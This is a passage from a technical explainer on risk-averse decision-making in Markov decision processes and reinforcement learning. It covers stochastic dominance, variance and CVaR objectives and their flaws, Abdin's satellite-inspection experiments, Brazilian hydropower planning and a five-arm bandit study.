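| Bandit, eight stages | 0.0500 (0.4%) | 0.0667 (2.8%) | 0.75 |
| Superconducting wire, second set | 2.32 (3.9%) | 1.96 (44%) | 1.18 |
| Assignment, Bernoulli, learned policies | 0.0242 (1.0%) | 0.0109 (1.2%) | 2.2 |

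## How do the two outcome distributions differ?

The exchange rates above reduce each policy to a mean and a standard deviation, but two returns can have the same values for both and still be distributed very differently. A return that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. A return that pays 8 with probability 0.9 and 18 otherwise has the same mean and standard deviation, but it never pays less than 8.

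Plotting the cumulative distribution functions of the two policies' returns on the same axes shows where they differ. F(r) is the probability of a return of at most r, so the policy with the lower curve at r is more likely to return more than r. The risk-averse policy usually has the lower curve at low returns, because it has fewer very bad outcomes, and the higher curve at high returns, because it also has fewer very good ones.

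In the two-offer problem, a seller with threshold t gets a price of at most r with probability F(r), which is tr for r below the threshold and (1 + t)r − t above it. For thresholds of 0.5 and 5/12, the curves cross at about 0.455. The more cautious seller, who uses 5/12, gets less than 0.3 in 12.5% of runs instead of 15%, and more than 0.8 in 28.3% instead of 30%. The lower threshold shifts probability from both ends to prices between 5/12 and 0.5, which occur in 11.8% of runs instead of 4.2%.

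### Stochastic dominance

Sometimes one distribution is better for a whole class of people, whatever their exact preferences. Return A has first-order dominance over return B if

F_A(r) ≤ F_B(r) for every r,

with a strict inequality somewhere. Everyone who prefers more to less then finds A at least as good as B, whatever their attitude to risk. If the curves cross, neither return has first-order dominance.

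Second-order dominance is a weaker condition. It compares average shortfalls below a target r:

E[max(0, r − A)] ≤ E[max(0, r − B)] for every r,

again with a strict inequality somewhere. The average shortfall is the area under the distribution function to the left of r. The curves may therefore cross, as long as the area that A saves on the left is never outweighed further right. Everyone who is risk-averse and maximises expected utility then finds A at least as good.

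Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 give the seller the same mean. The cumulative distribution for 0.4 is lower up to a price of 0.5 and higher after that, and the area between the curves above 0.5 doesn't match the area below it until the price reaches 1. The lower threshold therefore has second-order dominance, and no risk-averse seller should prefer 0.6.

A policy with a lower mean can't dominate in either sense. If r is higher than any possible return, the average shortfall is r minus the mean, so the policy with the lower mean has the larger shortfall and fails the second-order condition. It also fails the first-order condition, because first-order dominance implies second-order dominance. So whenever risk aversion lowers the mean, some risk-averse people will still prefer the risk-neutral policy, even if only those who are very slightly risk-averse.

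The risk-neutral policy often doesn't dominate the risk-averse one either. A threshold of 0.5 gives the seller a higher mean price than a threshold of 5/12, but also a higher chance of a very low price. The choice depends on how much the seller minds low prices.

Comparing only mean and variance can miss such a conflict. A threshold of 0.25 gives a lower mean and a higher standard deviation than 0.30, so 0.30 is better under every mean–variance objective. But the chance of getting less than 0.2 is 5% at the lower threshold and 6% at the higher one, so 0.30 doesn't dominate 0.25. For a seller with exponential utility and θ of about 8.6, 0.25 is the best threshold.

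### The satellite missions

Abdin's inspection study reports the tails of the outcome distributions as well as their means and variances. Each satellite has a value drawn uniformly between 1 and 4. At any time, two of the uninspected satellites are dangerous, and the more valuable ones are more likely to be dangerous. A failed inspection still uses up the travel time, and the spacecraft can't try again.

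For a satellite of value v, the dangerous inspection has a mean reward of 0.85v + 0.925, which is higher than v for every value in the range. Its variance is 0.1275(v + 10.5)², or 21.5 for a satellite worth 2.5. If each inspection of that satellite is scored on its own as the mean minus λ times the variance, the dangerous one scores about 0.9 at λ = 0.1 and −3.4 at λ = 0.3, while the safe one scores 2.5. The safe inspection scores higher whenever λ is above 0.026.

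For each possible next satellite, the planner learns a distribution of the return still to come, which a neural network predicts from the state of the mission as 200 evenly spaced quantiles. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between these quantiles and the reward received plus the quantiles predicted from the next state. The planner then scores each reachable satellite by the mean of its 200 quantiles minus λ times their variance, and picks the one with the highest score.

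Abdin trained three policies for each λ with different random seeds and tested them all on the same 4,000 missions. The table also includes a planner that picks reachable satellites at random and two policies from the exact efficient frontier. The lower decile is the 10% quantile, and a net loss is a total return below zero.

| Policy | Mean return | Variance | Lower decile | Chance of a net loss |
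|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| Learned, λ = 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| Learned, λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| Learned, λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |
| Frontier, variance near 28.7 | about 8.2 | 28.3 | −2.20 | 14.2% |
| Frontier, variance near 20.2 | about 7.1 | 20.5 | −2.49 | 11.6% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the mean return by about a quarter and the chance of a net loss by about 40%. The fall in the chance of a loss is far too large to be luck, since it would be about eight times its standard error even if each figure came from only 4,000 separate runs.

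As usual, the risk-neutral policy produces more high returns and more losses, while the policy with λ = 0.3 produces more moderate returns. The worst return in 12,000 test runs was −14.8 with λ = 0.3, compared with −22.6 for the risk-neutral policy. The λ = 0.3 policy has a lower mean mostly because it gets fewer of the high returns that come from successful dangerous inspections.

The standard deviation falls from 6.50 to 4.49, so the mean falls by 1.14 units for each unit of standard deviation removed. For a single choice between a safe and a dangerous inspection of the same satellite, the rate was 0.12. In a whole mission, avoiding danger often means flying to a different satellite, which may be less valuable or further away. The average number of inspections also falls, from 2.99 to 2.52.

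Random choice, which ignores all available information, has a higher mean return than the cautious policy with λ = 0.3, but it produces a net loss almost twice as often. An operator who looked only at average returns would rank random choice above the cautious policy.

### Equal variance, unequal tails

Checking every visiting order is enough to find Abdin's frontier because the result of an inspection changes only the reward, not where the spacecraft can go next. The dangerous satellites change only once, after the third inspection, when a single satellite remains and is certain to be dangerous. No result therefore helps in choosing the next satellite, so the best policy for each mission is a fixed visiting order. The mean and variance of each order are sums over its inspections.

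The learned policies have 94% to 96% of the highest mean possible at their variance. The frontier policies, which reach that maximum, are therefore slightly better by the mean–variance standard, but their tails are much worse. Near a variance of 20, the frontier policy's mean is about 0.4 higher than the learned policy's, but its chance of a net loss is 11.6% instead of 7.5%. Near a variance of 28, the frontier policy has a net loss more often than even the learned risk-neutral policy, whose variance is 42.3.

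If returns were normally distributed, their mean and variance would determine the chance of a loss. That chance would be about 6% for both frontier policies, roughly half the true figure or less. For the learned policies, it would fall from 8.4% to 6.9% as λ rose from 0 to 0.3, but it actually falls from 12.9% to 7.5%. The normal approximation therefore understates both the chance of a loss and how much raising λ reduces it.

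Abdin attributes the difference in tails to the kind of variance each method reduces. The frontier uses the variance over all 4,000 missions, which includes differences between missions with good and poor prospects. The learned planner penalises the variance of the outcomes still possible from its current state, most of which comes from dangerous inspections.

Minimising the variance over all missions can reward lowering the better returns as much as it rewards avoiding failures. Suppose half of all missions offer a guaranteed return of 12 and the other half a guaranteed 4. No mission involves any risk once it has begun, but the variance over all missions is 16. A planner that accepts 8 in the missions offering 12 cuts the variance to 4 without making any mission safer.

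### Why variance punishes good outcomes

Variance counts a return far above the mean as just as bad as one equally far below. Suppose a run is heading for a return of g, and the policy could add a small extra reward to it. For each unit added, the run's contribution to the mean rises by 1 and its contribution to the variance by 2(g − m), where m is the mean return. Under an objective of mean minus λ times variance, the extra reward is therefore worth having only if

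g < m + 1/(2λ).

Above that level, more reward makes the objective worse.

In *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) examine how a variance penalty affects policies in problems with non-negative rewards and no fixed number of steps. Baier, Piribauer and Ocan Sankur had already proved that once the collected reward passes a certain bound, the best policy under such a penalty must minimise the expected reward from then on. Baier, Piribauer and Starke call this a conceptual flaw. A risk-averse decision-maker wants to avoid bad outcomes and has no reason to turn down more reward after a good start.

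The seller who refuses first offers close to 1 behaves the same way. At λ = 1, extra reward becomes harmful above 1.12, which is higher than any offer. At λ = 20, it becomes harmful above 0.56, and the seller accepts a first offer only if it is between about 0.27 and 0.86.

Accepting a first offer of 0.95, for example, would yield 0.45 more on average than waiting, but it would add 1.7 to the penalty.

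The seller's policy at λ = 20 has a mean of 0.536 and a standard deviation of 0.228. Accepting every offer above 0.27 gives a mean of 0.598 and a standard deviation of 0.242. The second policy first-order dominates the first, because it differs only in taking a certain price of at least 0.86 where the first waits for a random second offer. Everyone who prefers more money to less should choose the second policy, but the first scores higher under the variance penalty.

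The flaw does little harm in the satellite missions because large deviations come mostly from failed inspections, so Abdin's variance penalty acts mainly on the lower tail. The flaw is more dangerous when outcomes have a long upper tail, or when λ is large relative to the scale of the rewards.

### Penalties that look only downwards

Penalising semivariance, the average squared shortfall below the mean, can still make the best policy minimise further reward after a good start. For every positive λ, however small, Baier and colleagues construct a problem in which this happens.

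In one example, half of all runs end with nothing. The rest collect a reward of k one or more times and can then take a further reward of 1. If k is greater than 1/λ, the best policy does not take the extra 1 once it has collected at least 2k. With λ = 0.1 and k = 11, for instance, it skips a free reward of 1 after collecting 22.

This happens because taking the extra reward raises the mean, which puts the runs that ended with nothing further below it. Semivariance squares the shortfall, so it increases in proportion to the average shortfall, and in a problem with large enough stakes this increase outweighs the reward. The seller has the same problem with semivariance, but refusing first offers close to 1 improves the objective only once λ exceeds about 17, compared with 9 for variance.

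Unlike variance, semivariance can also make it best to choose between actions at random. In another example from Baier and colleagues, one action gives a guaranteed 40 and the other gives 0 or 100 with equal probability. At λ = 0.01, always taking the guaranteed 40 scores 40 and always gambling scores 37.5. Gambling with a probability of about 0.21 scores higher, at 40.2.

A penalty on absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean without squaring, never outweighs the gain from improving an outcome if the penalty's weight is small enough. Raising an above-average outcome that has probability q by one unit raises the mean by q. Every below-average outcome is then q further below the mean, so the average shortfall rises by q times the probability of a below-average outcome. That probability is less than 1, so if the weight on the shortfall is at most 1, the mean rises by more than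 the penalty does. Absolute deviation is twice the average shortfall, so its weight can be at most 1/2.

Baier and colleagues prove that within this limit, some best policy maximises expected further reward once the collected reward reaches the highest achievable mean, rounded up. They also show that the limit can't be relaxed. In their example, a run earns nothing with probability 0.8, and the policy can influence the reward only in the remaining runs. The absolute deviation is then 1.6 times the mean. With a weight of 0.75, the objective is the mean minus 1.2 times the mean, so the best policy earns as little as possible.

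The most reliable remedy they study replaces the moving mean with a fixed target t. The objective is then

E[G − λ max(0, t − G)].

More reward always raises the quantity inside the brackets, so the best policy never discards reward, however large λ is. With a target of 0.5 and λ = 20, the seller accepts every first offer above 0.381, including the highest ones. The drawback is that someone has to choose the target.

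A fixed target is also easier to compute with. A program can add the reward collected so far to the state, stop counting at t, and solve an ordinary expected-value problem. This took Baier and colleagues 40 minutes for a model with about 18 million states and a target of 13. For absolute deviation, the best policy may have to randomise, and finding it requires solving a quadratic program that can be exponentially larger than the original problem. Their largest test had about 200,000 states and took less than 200 seconds. These experiments measured computing time and didn't test how sensible the resulting policies are in practice.

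### Hydropower in Brazil

Brazil's electricity grid operator, ONS, adopted a risk-averse policy after electricity rationing in 2001 and 2002 cast doubt on its practice of planning for the lowest expected cost. In 2010, hydroelectric plants made up 77% of the country's generating capacity, according to Georgia Tech's *Optimization Modeling Helps Control Electricity Supply Continuity in Brazil* (2013). Using the water in the reservoirs makes electricity cheap now, but storing it protects against a drought, when ONS would have to burn expensive fuel or cut off customers. ONS worked with Alexander Shapiro and Wajdi Tekaya at Georgia Tech on the risk-averse version and built the result into the program that sets operating policy and prices.

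Shapiro, Tekaya and colleagues (2012), in *Worst-case-expectation approach to optimization under uncertainty*, describe the planning problem, which covers 120 months and groups the reservoirs into four regions. Each month's cost is the cost of fuel plus a penalty for unmet demand, and the penalty per unit rises about fivefold as the shortage deepens. Since these are costs, the bad outcomes are at the upper end of the distribution.

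The risk-averse objective is nested, meaning that at each stage it combines the average of future costs with the average of the worst few percent. Shapiro and Tekaya's team tried different weights on the bad outcomes in steps of 0.05, using either the worst 5% or the worst 10%. A weight of 0.15 on the worst 5% gave the lowest 99% quantile of cost. Larger weights did not lower it further, so past some point, making the objective more risk-averse stops reducing extreme costs.

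In *Risk neutral and risk averse approaches to multistage stochastic programming*, Tekaya found that the risk-averse policy lowered the high quantiles of costs at individual stages but raised the average total cost, an increase Tekaya calls the price of risk aversion. Risk aversion can also change the timing of costs. Khatami, Silva and colleagues (2020) studied hydropower planning and investment portfolios with a related risk measure and found higher expected costs in the early stages, as a hedge.

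*Risk Neutral Reformulation Approach to Risk Averse Stochastic Programming* (Liu and Shapiro, 2020) interprets the nested objective as an expected cost with more weight on the worst outcomes. Its version of the Brazilian model has 100 equally likely outcomes for water inflow at each stage and puts a weight of 0.2 on the worst 5%. The five worst outcomes then count for 4.8% each and the other 95 for 0.8% each. Most of the worst outcomes at a given stage stayed the same throughout the computation, so Liu and Shapiro could fix these weights in advance and solve an ordinary expected-cost problem. Over 3,000 simulated inflow sequences, the two methods gave similar decisions and similar costs. The risk-averse planner therefore acts much like a risk-neutral one who expects the worst inflows nearly five times as often as they occur. The exact solution of the assignment problem had the same form,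 with more pessimistic job values.

Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on whether the operator cares more about the distribution of total cost or of monthly costs. Shapiro and colleagues compared the risk-averse policy with one designed to withstand unexpectedly high demand. When demand matched the forecast, the second policy had a lower average total cost and almost the same 95% and 99% quantiles. But the risk-averse policy had the lower 99% quantile of cost in most individual months. Shapiro (2019), in *Risk neutral, distributionally robust and risk averse multistage stochastic programming*, describes the goal as controlling risk at every stage, and notes that the nested objective has no intuitive meaning as a measure of total cost. An operator worried about price spikes and blackouts has good reason to look at monthly costs, because low costs in a later year don't undo the harm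 caused by rationing.

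## Why may a learned policy lose more mean than it has to?

When both policies in a comparison are learned, the difference between their means reflects both the effect of a narrower spread and how far each policy's mean falls short of that of the best possible policy of its kind. It equals the difference in mean between the two best possible policies, plus the shortfall of the learned risk-averse policy, minus the shortfall of the learned risk-neutral one.

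Abdin's satellite missions are small enough to separate the unavoidable loss in mean return from the shortfalls of the learned policies. The highest possible mean is 9.60, and the best policy with a variance similar to that of the learned λ = 0.3 policy has a mean of about 7.1, so the unavoidable loss is about 2.5. The learned risk-neutral policy has a mean of 8.96 and the learned λ = 0.3 policy has a mean of 6.66, so the measured loss is 2.3. The measured loss is smaller because the risk-neutral policy falls about 0.6 short of the best possible mean, while the risk-averse policy falls about 0.4 short of the best mean at its variance.

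In this case the errors nearly cancel, because the risk-neutral policy reaches only 93% of its highest possible mean, and the risk-averse policies fall about as far short of theirs. If the risk-neutral learner alone had found its optimum, the measured loss would have been 2.9. The measured loss from risk aversion can be too small if the risk-neutral learner falls short of its optimum, or too large if the risk-averse learner does.

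### The best action depends on rewards already collected

A planner who maximises the mean can ignore past rewards, because they add the same amount to the total whatever happens next. The best policy therefore needs only the current state, and a program can compute it one stage at a time, starting from the end. This doesn't work for the variance of the total, because an extra reward moves a run towards the mean if the run has gone badly so far and away from it if the run has gone well.

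Mannor and Tsitsiklis show how much a policy can lose by ignoring the past. They use the two-step problem described earlier, in which the decision-maker receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a reward of 0 or 1. In this version, the decision-maker can also end the run immediately and receive nothing, and the variance of the total must be zero.

A policy that depends only on the current state can't adjust its second reward to offset the first. Its total would vary if it continued, so it has to end the run at once, for a mean of 0. A policy that also depends on the first reward can offset it, so that the total is always 1. A learning program limited to policies that use only the current state would miss this solution however long it trained.

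Sometimes a policy that uses only the current state and the reward collected so far still loses more mean than it has to. In the earlier example, the choice was between a certain 0 and a gamble with a mean and variance of 1, and the variance could not exceed 0.5. Suppose the process first passes through one of two states, neither of which affects any reward. A policy that ignores which state occurred and doesn't randomise must still take the 0. But if the less likely state has a probability of 0.29 or less, a policy that remembers the state can gamble after that one and take the 0 after the other, which gives a positive mean and keeps the variance within the limit.

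The earlier state serves only as a source of randomness here. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that a randomised policy that uses only the time, the current state and the reward collected so far can achieve any mean and variance that a policy using the full history can.

### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

Adding the collected reward to the state makes the problem larger, sometimes enormously. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. A fast method for every such problem would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

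Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For example, 3, 5 and 8 can, because 3 + 5 = 8, but 3, 5 and 10 can't. The answer can be very hard to find when the list is long and the numbers are large.

They turn the puzzle into a decision problem as follows:

1. With probability ½, the run ends immediately with a total of 0.
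2. Otherwise, the process visits one state for each number in the list.
3. At each state, the decision-maker either gains that number or loses it.

Half of all runs end with 0, so the variance is zero only if the other half also end with 0. That requires the gains to equal the losses, which is possible only if the list splits into two groups with equal sums. A program that could quickly tell whether a zero-variance policy exists could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. The only randomness in this problem is one coin flip at the start, so the difficulty comes from the number of possible totals.

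The problem is easier when all rewards are whole numbers of moderate size. If no reward exceeds K in absolute value, the total over T steps can take at most 2KT + 1 values. With rewards between −10 and 10 over 20 steps, that is at most 401 totals to track for each state. For policies that can randomise and use the reward collected so far, a linear program can determine whether any policy has a given mean and at most a given variance. For policies that see only the current state, the problem stays NP-hard even when the numbers are small.

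The linear program works because fixing the mean turns a limit on the variance into a limit on the mean of the squared return. Both means are weighted sums of the probabilities of the possible returns. If the mean isn't fixed, the limit on the variance also involves the square of the mean, which is not such a sum. Mannor and Tsitsiklis offer only an approximate method for that case.

### Fixing a target for the mean

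Xia and Yu also remove the difficulty by fixing a number in advance. Their method relies on the fact that the average squared distance from a number y is smallest when y is the mean:

Var[G] = min over y of E[(G − y)²].

The best value of mean minus λ times variance is therefore

max over y of { max over policies of E[G − λ(G − y)²] }.

For a fixed target y, the inner problem is an ordinary expected-value problem. The program adds to the state a number that starts at y and falls by each reward received. At the end of the run, the program subtracts λ times the square of what remains of that number. It can then find the best policy by working backwards from the last stage.

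Solving this for every possible target would take too long, so Xia and Yu update the target as Ma and colleagues' portfolio algorithm does. They use the mean of each new policy as the next target until the policy stops changing. Each policy change improves the objective, and the process ends after finitely many rounds.

For the seller in the two-offer problem with λ = 1, this method finds the best threshold to four decimal places in two rounds. The first round starts from the risk-neutral mean of 0.625 and gives a threshold of 0.4366, and the second gives 0.4364.

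The method can also stop at the wrong policy, because the best achievable value may have several peaks as y varies. In the earlier two-step problem, without the option to end the run at once and with λ = 1.5, always choosing 1 has a mean of 1.5 and scores 1.125, while compensating for the first reward scores 1.

If the program starts from the policy that always chooses 0, its first target is 0.5. The compensating policy is best for that target, and it raises the target to 1. After a first reward of 1, choosing 0 now scores 1, while choosing 1 scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the program keeps the compensating policy and stops. This policy gives up a third of the highest possible mean, even though the risk-neutral policy scores better on the program's own objective. The loss of 0.5 also exceeds the ceiling of 0.375 (λ times the variance removed), so comparing the result with the risk-neutral policy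 would reveal the mistake.

The portfolio algorithm failed in the same way when it kept everything in the liquid asset. In Xia and Yu's experiments, the method always found the best policy for a portfolio problem and a queueing problem, but it found only local optima for inventory management. They prove that it finds the best policy under a further condition, which multi-period portfolio selection meets. For other problems, it makes sense to run the method from several starting policies and keep the result with the highest score.

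### Splitting CVaR into stages

CVaR also depends on the whole return. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a way to optimise it stage by stage by tracking how the worst runs are divided among the states. The method became popular but turned out to be wrong.

Suppose the objective is the average of the worst fraction α of runs, and the next state is s with probability pₛ. If a share ζₛ of those worst runs passes through s, they make up a fraction αζₛ/pₛ of all the runs that reach s. For a fixed policy,

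CVaR_α = min over the shares of { sum over s of ζₛ × CVaR at level αζₛ/pₛ of the return from s }.

This formula is correct. The 2015 method also picks the best action separately for every state and level, then minimises over the shares. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can give the wrong answer no matter how finely the program divides up the levels.

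In one counterexample, a run starts in one of two equally likely states, and the objective is the average outcome of the worst half of runs. One state always yields 10. In the other, the decision-maker chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6.

- Under the policy that takes the certain 0, half of all runs end with 0 and half with 10. The worst half averages 0.
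- Under the policy that gambles, the total is −50 in 20% of runs, 10 in 50% and 100 in 30%. The worst half averages (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the 2015 method gives 4. It gives this value when 60% of the worst runs start in the state with the choice. The worst 60% of the gamble's outcomes average 0, the same as the certain payment, so the total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. At any other division of the worst runs, one of the two actions gives more than 4, and the method calculates the value as if the decision-maker would take that action. A real policy must use one action, and which runs make up its worst half depends on that choice. The two actions also tie at the 60% level, so the calculation gives no reason to avoid the gamble, whose actual value is −14.

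The dual static CVaR decomposition gives each state a risk level and picks the action for that level. Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the resulting value is correct only if the levels also match the policy's actual worst runs.

They apply this test to another problem from Hau and colleagues, in which one state has three actions. For the worst half of runs, the method assigns that state a level of 0.5 and picks the second action, although the third is best. But the worst half then consists of every run through that state, so the level should be 1, and at that level the same policy takes the first action. No assignment of levels is consistent, so the method overestimates the policy's value.

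Godbout and Durand prove that a single computation cannot, in general, give the best policy for every α, which was supposed to be another advantage of the method. In the same problem, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the three-action state at level 0.5, but each needs a different action there. No algorithm can therefore find a rule based only on the state and the level that is right for all three.

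The simpler problem with the gamble has the same conflict, because the level is 0.6 at both α = 0.3 and α = 0.8, but the best action differs. At α = 0.3, the certain payment is best, and the worst 30% of runs make up 60% of those that reach the choice. At α = 0.8, the gamble is best, and the worst 80% of runs also include 60% of those that reach the choice.

Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk aversion that matters. The older approach of adding the collected reward to the state already does this, and Hau and colleagues note that their counterexample doesn't affect it. They also prove that a similar split by stages is correct for quantiles, because the quantile formula takes a maximum over the levels instead of a minimum, so choosing actions first doesn't change the result.

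### Penalties that add up over stages

Ruszczyński and Zhang's nested objective avoids these problems, since its best policy needs only the current state. But because it applies a penalty at every stage, it can lower the mean more than someone concerned with the total return would want.

For normally distributed rewards, the Gini deviation is the standard deviation divided by √π, or 0.56 standard deviations. With ϰ = 0.5, the two-draw measure subtracts half of that, so applying it once to the total lowers the score by 0.28 standard deviations.

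Suppose the total is the sum of eight independent rewards, each with standard deviation s. Nesting subtracts 0.28s at each stage, or about 2.26s altogether. The standard deviation of the total is only √8 × s, or 2.83s, so the nested penalty is 0.80 standard deviations of the total. Over n equal stages, nesting multiplies the penalty by √n.

The penalty also determines how much mean is worth giving up. With roughly normal returns, someone who applies the measure once to the total should accept a loss of at most 0.28 units of mean for each unit of standard deviation removed. If the measure is nested over eight equal stages, the limit rises to about 0.80. The learned assignment policy gave up 0.74 with deterministic rewards, and the exact policy gave up 0.66. Both losses exceed 0.28, so the risk-averse policy is worse than the risk-neutral policy when the same measure, with the same ϰ, is applied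 once to the total.

The assignment problem doesn't match these assumptions exactly. Its job values are uniform, its stages are neither equal nor independent, and the nested penalty applies only to the seven jobs whose values are unknown at the first decision. The stage variances calculated earlier imply that the nested penalty falls by about 0.025 from the exact risk-neutral policy to the exact risk-averse one, which more than justifies the loss of 0.0144 in the mean. A single penalty on the total would fall by only about 0.006.

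The same thing happens in the two-offer problem. With ϰ = 0.5, the seller gives up 0.0035 in mean return if the risk measure is nested, nearly six times the 0.0006 if it applies to the whole return.

The extra loss may be justified if the decision-maker suffers from bad luck at each stage and so has reason to penalise each one. If only the total matters to them, they can partly correct for nesting by choosing a smaller ϰ. With eight equal stages, a ϰ of 0.5/√8, or about 0.18, makes the nested penalty as large as a single penalty with ϰ = 0.5.

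### Errors that grow with the horizon

Nesting can also make the best policy harder to learn. Ruszczyński and Zhang measure this by the regret, which adds up, over all training episodes, how much worse the current policy is than the best one under the nested measure. They prove that with high probability the regret grows no faster than

d^(3/2) × H × N^(H−1) × √K,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, H the number of stages, N ≥ 2 the number of sampled outcomes per decision and K the number of episodes. Average regret per episode therefore falls in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the guarantee takes four times as many episodes.

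The exponential growth with the horizon occurs because a risk-averse measure can magnify an error in a later value again at every earlier stage. The measure gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability, so an error that falls on a bad outcome also gets more weight.

For the mixture of the mean and the worse of two draws, the largest weight is 1 + ϰ times the ordinary one. With ϰ = 0.5, the horizon factor in the bound is

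1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5^(H−1).

For eight stages, this is about 49, compared with 8 for the risk-neutral version. Matching the risk-neutral guarantee would take about 38 times as many episodes, because the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the ratio of these two numbers. For sixteen stages, it would take nearly 7,000 times as many.

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual learning can be much faster. With deterministic rewards, the learned assignment policy came very close to the exact one after 5,000 episodes. But better analysis won't always remove the exponential growth. Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a proof that no learning method can avoid it under exponential utility.

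The guarantee also requires the features to describe the risk-adjusted values exactly. They don't in the assignment problem with Bernoulli rewards, so some error would remain no matter how many episodes were run. This may have contributed to the poor exchange rate of 2.2, although sampling error could also explain it.

### Choosing among policies with the same CVaR

Because CVaR ignores outcomes above its quantile, a policy can reach the best possible CVaR and still have a lower mean return than necessary. In *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022) propose choosing the policy with the highest mean among those with the best CVaR.

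Suppose a delivery company wants to minimise the average cost of its worst 10% of trips. On one trip in ten, the van breaks down and the trip costs 10 whatever the driver does. On the other trips, the driver can take a road that always costs 5, or one that costs 2 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1. The worst 10% of trips cost 10 on average either way, because even the bad outcome on the second road costs less than a breakdown. But the average cost over all trips is 5.5 with the first road and 3.34 with the second.

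The 2015 method would choose the first road. It describes CVaR as a game against an adversary who can make bad outcomes more likely, up to a limit. In this example, the adversary makes a breakdown certain. If the trip avoids a breakdown, it reaches a situation the adversary gave zero probability, and the method then plans for the worst possible outcome. It therefore compares a cost of 5 with a cost of 8, regardless of how rarely the 8 occurs.

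Rigter and colleagues instead let the policy minimise expected cost once no possible outcome can affect the worst tail. The policy is cautious at first and may take more risk if the early outcomes are good. In four test problems, including road navigation with journey times based on real traffic data, this lowered the expected cost compared with the 2015 method while keeping the best CVaR.

Their algorithm still uses the 2015 method to find the best CVaR, so it could start from the wrong value in problems like the counterexample with the gamble. Breaking ties by the mean doesn't itself depend on that method. Mixing some of the mean into the objective, as Yu and Shen did, also breaks ties, but it may lower CVaR slightly to improve the mean.

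Breaking ties this way can widen the spread. In the delivery example, the second road raises the standard deviation of the cost from 1.5 to 2.8. This doesn't matter to a company that cares only about its worst trips, but one that wants predictable costs should use a different objective.

### When rescaling a reward stops learning

A variance penalty can also stop a program from learning the task at all. *An Alternative to Variance* reports that methods that penalise variance fail in a maze after the researchers rescale the reward for reaching the goal. In the maze used in the 2025 follow-up by Luo and colleagues, variance and semivariance were the only penalties that failed.

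A simple calculation shows how a larger goal reward can cause such a failure. Suppose a run earns b if it reaches the goal and nothing otherwise, and the current policy reaches it with probability p. The objective of mean minus λ times variance is

pb − λb²p(1 − p).

Raising p slightly improves the score only if λb(1 − 2p) is less than 1. With λ = 0.08 and a goal worth 10, this condition always holds, so the program learns to reach the goal more often. If the goal is worth 20, the condition holds only when p is above about 0.19. A new policy that reaches the goal in 10% of runs would improve its score by reaching it less often, so learning would push it towards never reaching the goal. Yet reaching it every time would give the best possible result, a return of 20 with no variance.

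The Gini deviation doesn't have this problem. In the same example it equals bp(1 − p), which grows in proportion to b instead of b². If its weight is at most 1, reaching the goal more often improves the objective, whatever the goal is worth.

If every reward doubles, halving the penalty weight λ restores the original trade-off. If only the goal reward changes, no single change to λ restores it, because the ratio between the goal reward and the other rewards has changed. A program that never learns to reach the goal can look extremely risk-averse because its mean is low and its variance is almost zero. Training the same program with λ = 0, or starting it from a policy that already reaches the goal, can show whether the penalty is preventing it from learning.

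## Can the risk-averse policy also have the higher mean?

By definition, no policy can have a higher mean return than an exact risk-neutral policy. Yet in several experiments the risk-averse policy had both the narrower spread and the higher mean. Unless this was luck in the test runs, either the risk-neutral optimization didn't find the policy with the highest mean, or it found the best policy for a model that differs from the test problem.

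### A bandit with five arms

The second experiment by Ruszczyński and Zhang produced such a result. It used a multi-armed bandit problem in which the decision-maker divides three units of capital at each stage among five options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Units cannot be split, so there are 35 possible allocations. Each arm that receives capital produces one normally distributed reward, which is multiplied by the number of units on that arm. Before each episode, the program draws every arm's mean between 0.3 and 0.7 and its standard deviation between 0.15 and 0.25.

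If every arm has a standard deviation of 0.2, putting all three units on one arm gives that stage's reward a standard deviation of 0.6. Putting one unit on each of three arms lowers it to 0.35. Spreading the capital also provides more information, because putting one unit on an arm reveals as much about it as putting three units on it.

The state consists of the decision-maker's beliefs about each arm. These are an estimated mean μ, a weight κ that measures the evidence behind it, and two numbers that describe the variance. After a reward R, Bayesian updating changes the estimated mean to

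μ + (R − μ)/(κ + 1),

and κ rises by 1. Every arm starts with κ = 1, so the initial estimate counts as much as one observation.

The program estimates the value of an allocation as a weighted sum of 13 features. Ten are the estimated means and standard deviations of the arms. The other three are the mean and standard deviation of the next reward, and the expected increase in the highest estimated mean after the next observation. Unlike in the assignment problem with deterministic rewards, there is no guarantee that these features can represent the exact values.

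Ruszczyński and Zhang trained each policy for 5,000 episodes and tested it on 10,000. For four-stage runs, they tried two sets of initial beliefs. The centred beliefs have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04 for every arm, which is about right on average. The beliefs they call non-informative have a mean and a variance of 1. The risk-averse policy had the smaller standard deviation and sometimes also the higher mean, and its advantage was clearer with the non-informative beliefs. Ruszczyński and Zhang show these results only as distribution functions, without the means.

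With eight stages, the usual trade-off returned. The risk-neutral policy had a mean of 13.0104 and a standard deviation of 2.4105, compared with 12.9604 and 2.3438 for the risk-averse policy. Ruszczyński and Zhang explain that once the decision-maker has found the best arm, the only remaining risk is noise in the rewards, and reducing that risk means putting capital on worse arms.

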